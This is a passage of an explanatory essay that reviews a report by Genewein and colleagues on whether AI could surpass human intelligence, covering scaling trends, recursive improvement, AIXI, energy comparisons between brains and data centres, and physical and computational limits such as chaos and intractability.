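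Machines can also be larger and faster than brains, and hold whole books in working memory. These differences matter even if no single machine is cleverer than a person. If a machine is only as skilled as a good chemist but thinks ten times as fast, a thousand copies would do 10,000 years of a chemist's thinking in a year.

Copies of a machine tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them helps less than a vote among different people. Records of what others did can also mislead a machine that doesn't know why they did it. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests that people developed deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines with fast connections may not need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text seem to acquire many human abstractions, but they aren't sure that this is enough.

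### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to their higher bar, which developers could follow at the same time.

The most predictable route beyond the human level is scaling. Computing power per dollar has been growing about 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these multiply "effective" computation by about ten each year, or by ten billion in a decade if the trends last. Another route is a new approach, such as a different network design or analogue hardware, but this is very hard to forecast.

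Large groups of human-level agents might also be superintelligent collectively, much as a company can design an airliner that no employee could design alone. The agents could specialise, or one program could coordinate millions of copies without layers of managers. Nobody yet knows how much near-identical models gain from collaborating, beyond what they gain from working in parallel.

In recursive improvement, AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, ability would in theory become infinite after two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each takes one and a half times as long, ability doubles only three times in the first eight years. Real growth can't become infinite, but it could be very fast before something slows it down. Genewein and colleagues say that researchers don't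 understand this process well enough to predict which pattern it will follow.

They also list seven obstacles, with possible ways round them:

| Obstacle | Possible way round it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, self-play and data from the systems' own actions |
| Money, chips and energy don't grow fast enough | Income from AI and better efficiency |
| Current neural networks aren't enough | Additions to them, or a new paradigm |
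| Research gets harder | AI researchers |
| Systems can't form new concepts | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups of agents |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | AI-made tests and open-ended goals |
| Society chooses to slow down | Competition between companies and countries may override the choice |

Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if effective computation grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. That would help with the thinking that research requires, but not necessarily with the experiments.

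The obstacle about concepts would most affect systems that learn from text. Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner argues that models inherit ideas such as "force" from people and cannot discover such ideas themselves. The report includes a thought experiment about a model whose training text contains only the science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, but no one person could have done that either. People needed more than two centuries of new observations and new mathematics, so the thought experiment shows the value of evidence from the world better than it shows a defect in machines. AlphaZero found its own way to evaluate chess positions without human concepts, but chess is much simpler than physics.

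### The universal agent

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, describes the far end of this progression mathematically. It maximises the Legg–Hutter score of intelligence. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Suppose it has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A 10-bit program might continue the alternation with 0, while a 20-bit program switches to 1 from then on. The shorter program starts with 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much weight. If the next symbol is 1, AIXI discards the shorter program and relies on those that still fit. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the surviving hypotheses. It explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward, so it needs no separate drive such as curiosity.

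AIXI is incomputable because it would have to find out what every program predicts. Some programs never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Approximations improve with more computation, but the simple ones need enormously more of it for small gains.

AIXI shows that the mathematics of learning and planning sets no limit at the human level, but not that networks trained on data will rise above it. Genewein and colleagues see predicting huge amounts of text as a limited approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, and think this gives some support to current methods. They also call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, which is fair, since a very poor approximation would fit the same description.

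### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while developers are building AI data centres that use around a gigawatt:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts = 50,000,000

Such a data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, but it does more than the work of one brain, since it can serve millions of people at once or train a model that others will copy. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a single H100 chip does enough arithmetic to match one brain. It uses about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

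In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argued that energy demands make superintelligence very unlikely with current kinds of computer. They assumed that computers would remain many orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, because human progress depends on people working together. They concluded that such a system would probably need far more energy than a highly industrialised country has available.

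The two assumptions multiply. For example, if a computer needs a million times a brain's power and has to match a million brains, it uses

20 watts × 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 20 trillion watts

That is about as much power as humanity uses. But under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence only has to beat individuals, not whole populations. This removes the second factor and leaves 20 megawatts, a small fraction of what one data centre uses. The first factor is also doubtful. Simulating a brain cell by cell takes a vast amount of power, but a machine may be able to do a brain's work without simulating its cells.

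For some tasks, machines already use less energy than people. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a question would take a person ten minutes, the machine uses less than a tenth of the energy that the person's brain would. But an agent that reasons for hours can use far more energy than a typical prompt.

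If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s and uses a kilowatt including cooling, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4 took about 350 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours by the age of twenty, a hundred-thousandth as much. But a company can train a model once and copy it, while each person has to learn separately. With more than 100,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy would be less than a brain uses by the age of twenty.

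Computing is also becoming more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Not all of that reduction comes from using less energy, and developers may use the savings for larger models. Energy could limit how many machines run and how long they work on a problem, but that is weak evidence that they can't surpass people.

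### What no intelligence can do

Some limits apply however intelligent a machine is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow even faster, and meteorologists generally expect detailed forecasts to fail beyond two or three weeks.

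Experiments take time as well. Suppose a research project needs six years of thinking and four years of clinical trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish in just over four years instead of ten, which is only about two and a half times as fast. It could save more time by choosing better experiments or running several at once, but a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years.

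In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the engineer Adams (2026) stresses a third limit: intractable problems constrain a superintelligence as they do people. He also says that no mathematical concept corresponds to intelligence, although the Legg–Hutter score is an attempt at one. He is right that intelligence doesn't remove computational limits, but a machine that faces the same limits as people may still get much closer to them.

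Even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess by exhaustive search, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A computer that checked a billion billion of them each second would need more than 200 billion times the age of the universe to check them all. Yet AlphaZero played far better than any person while considering only 80,000 positions a second.

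A careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Such limits would stop machines at the human level in general only if most important tasks resembled noughts and crosses. Designing drugs, proving theorems and running companies are much more like chess, since nobody has reason to think that the best people are close to the best possible performance.
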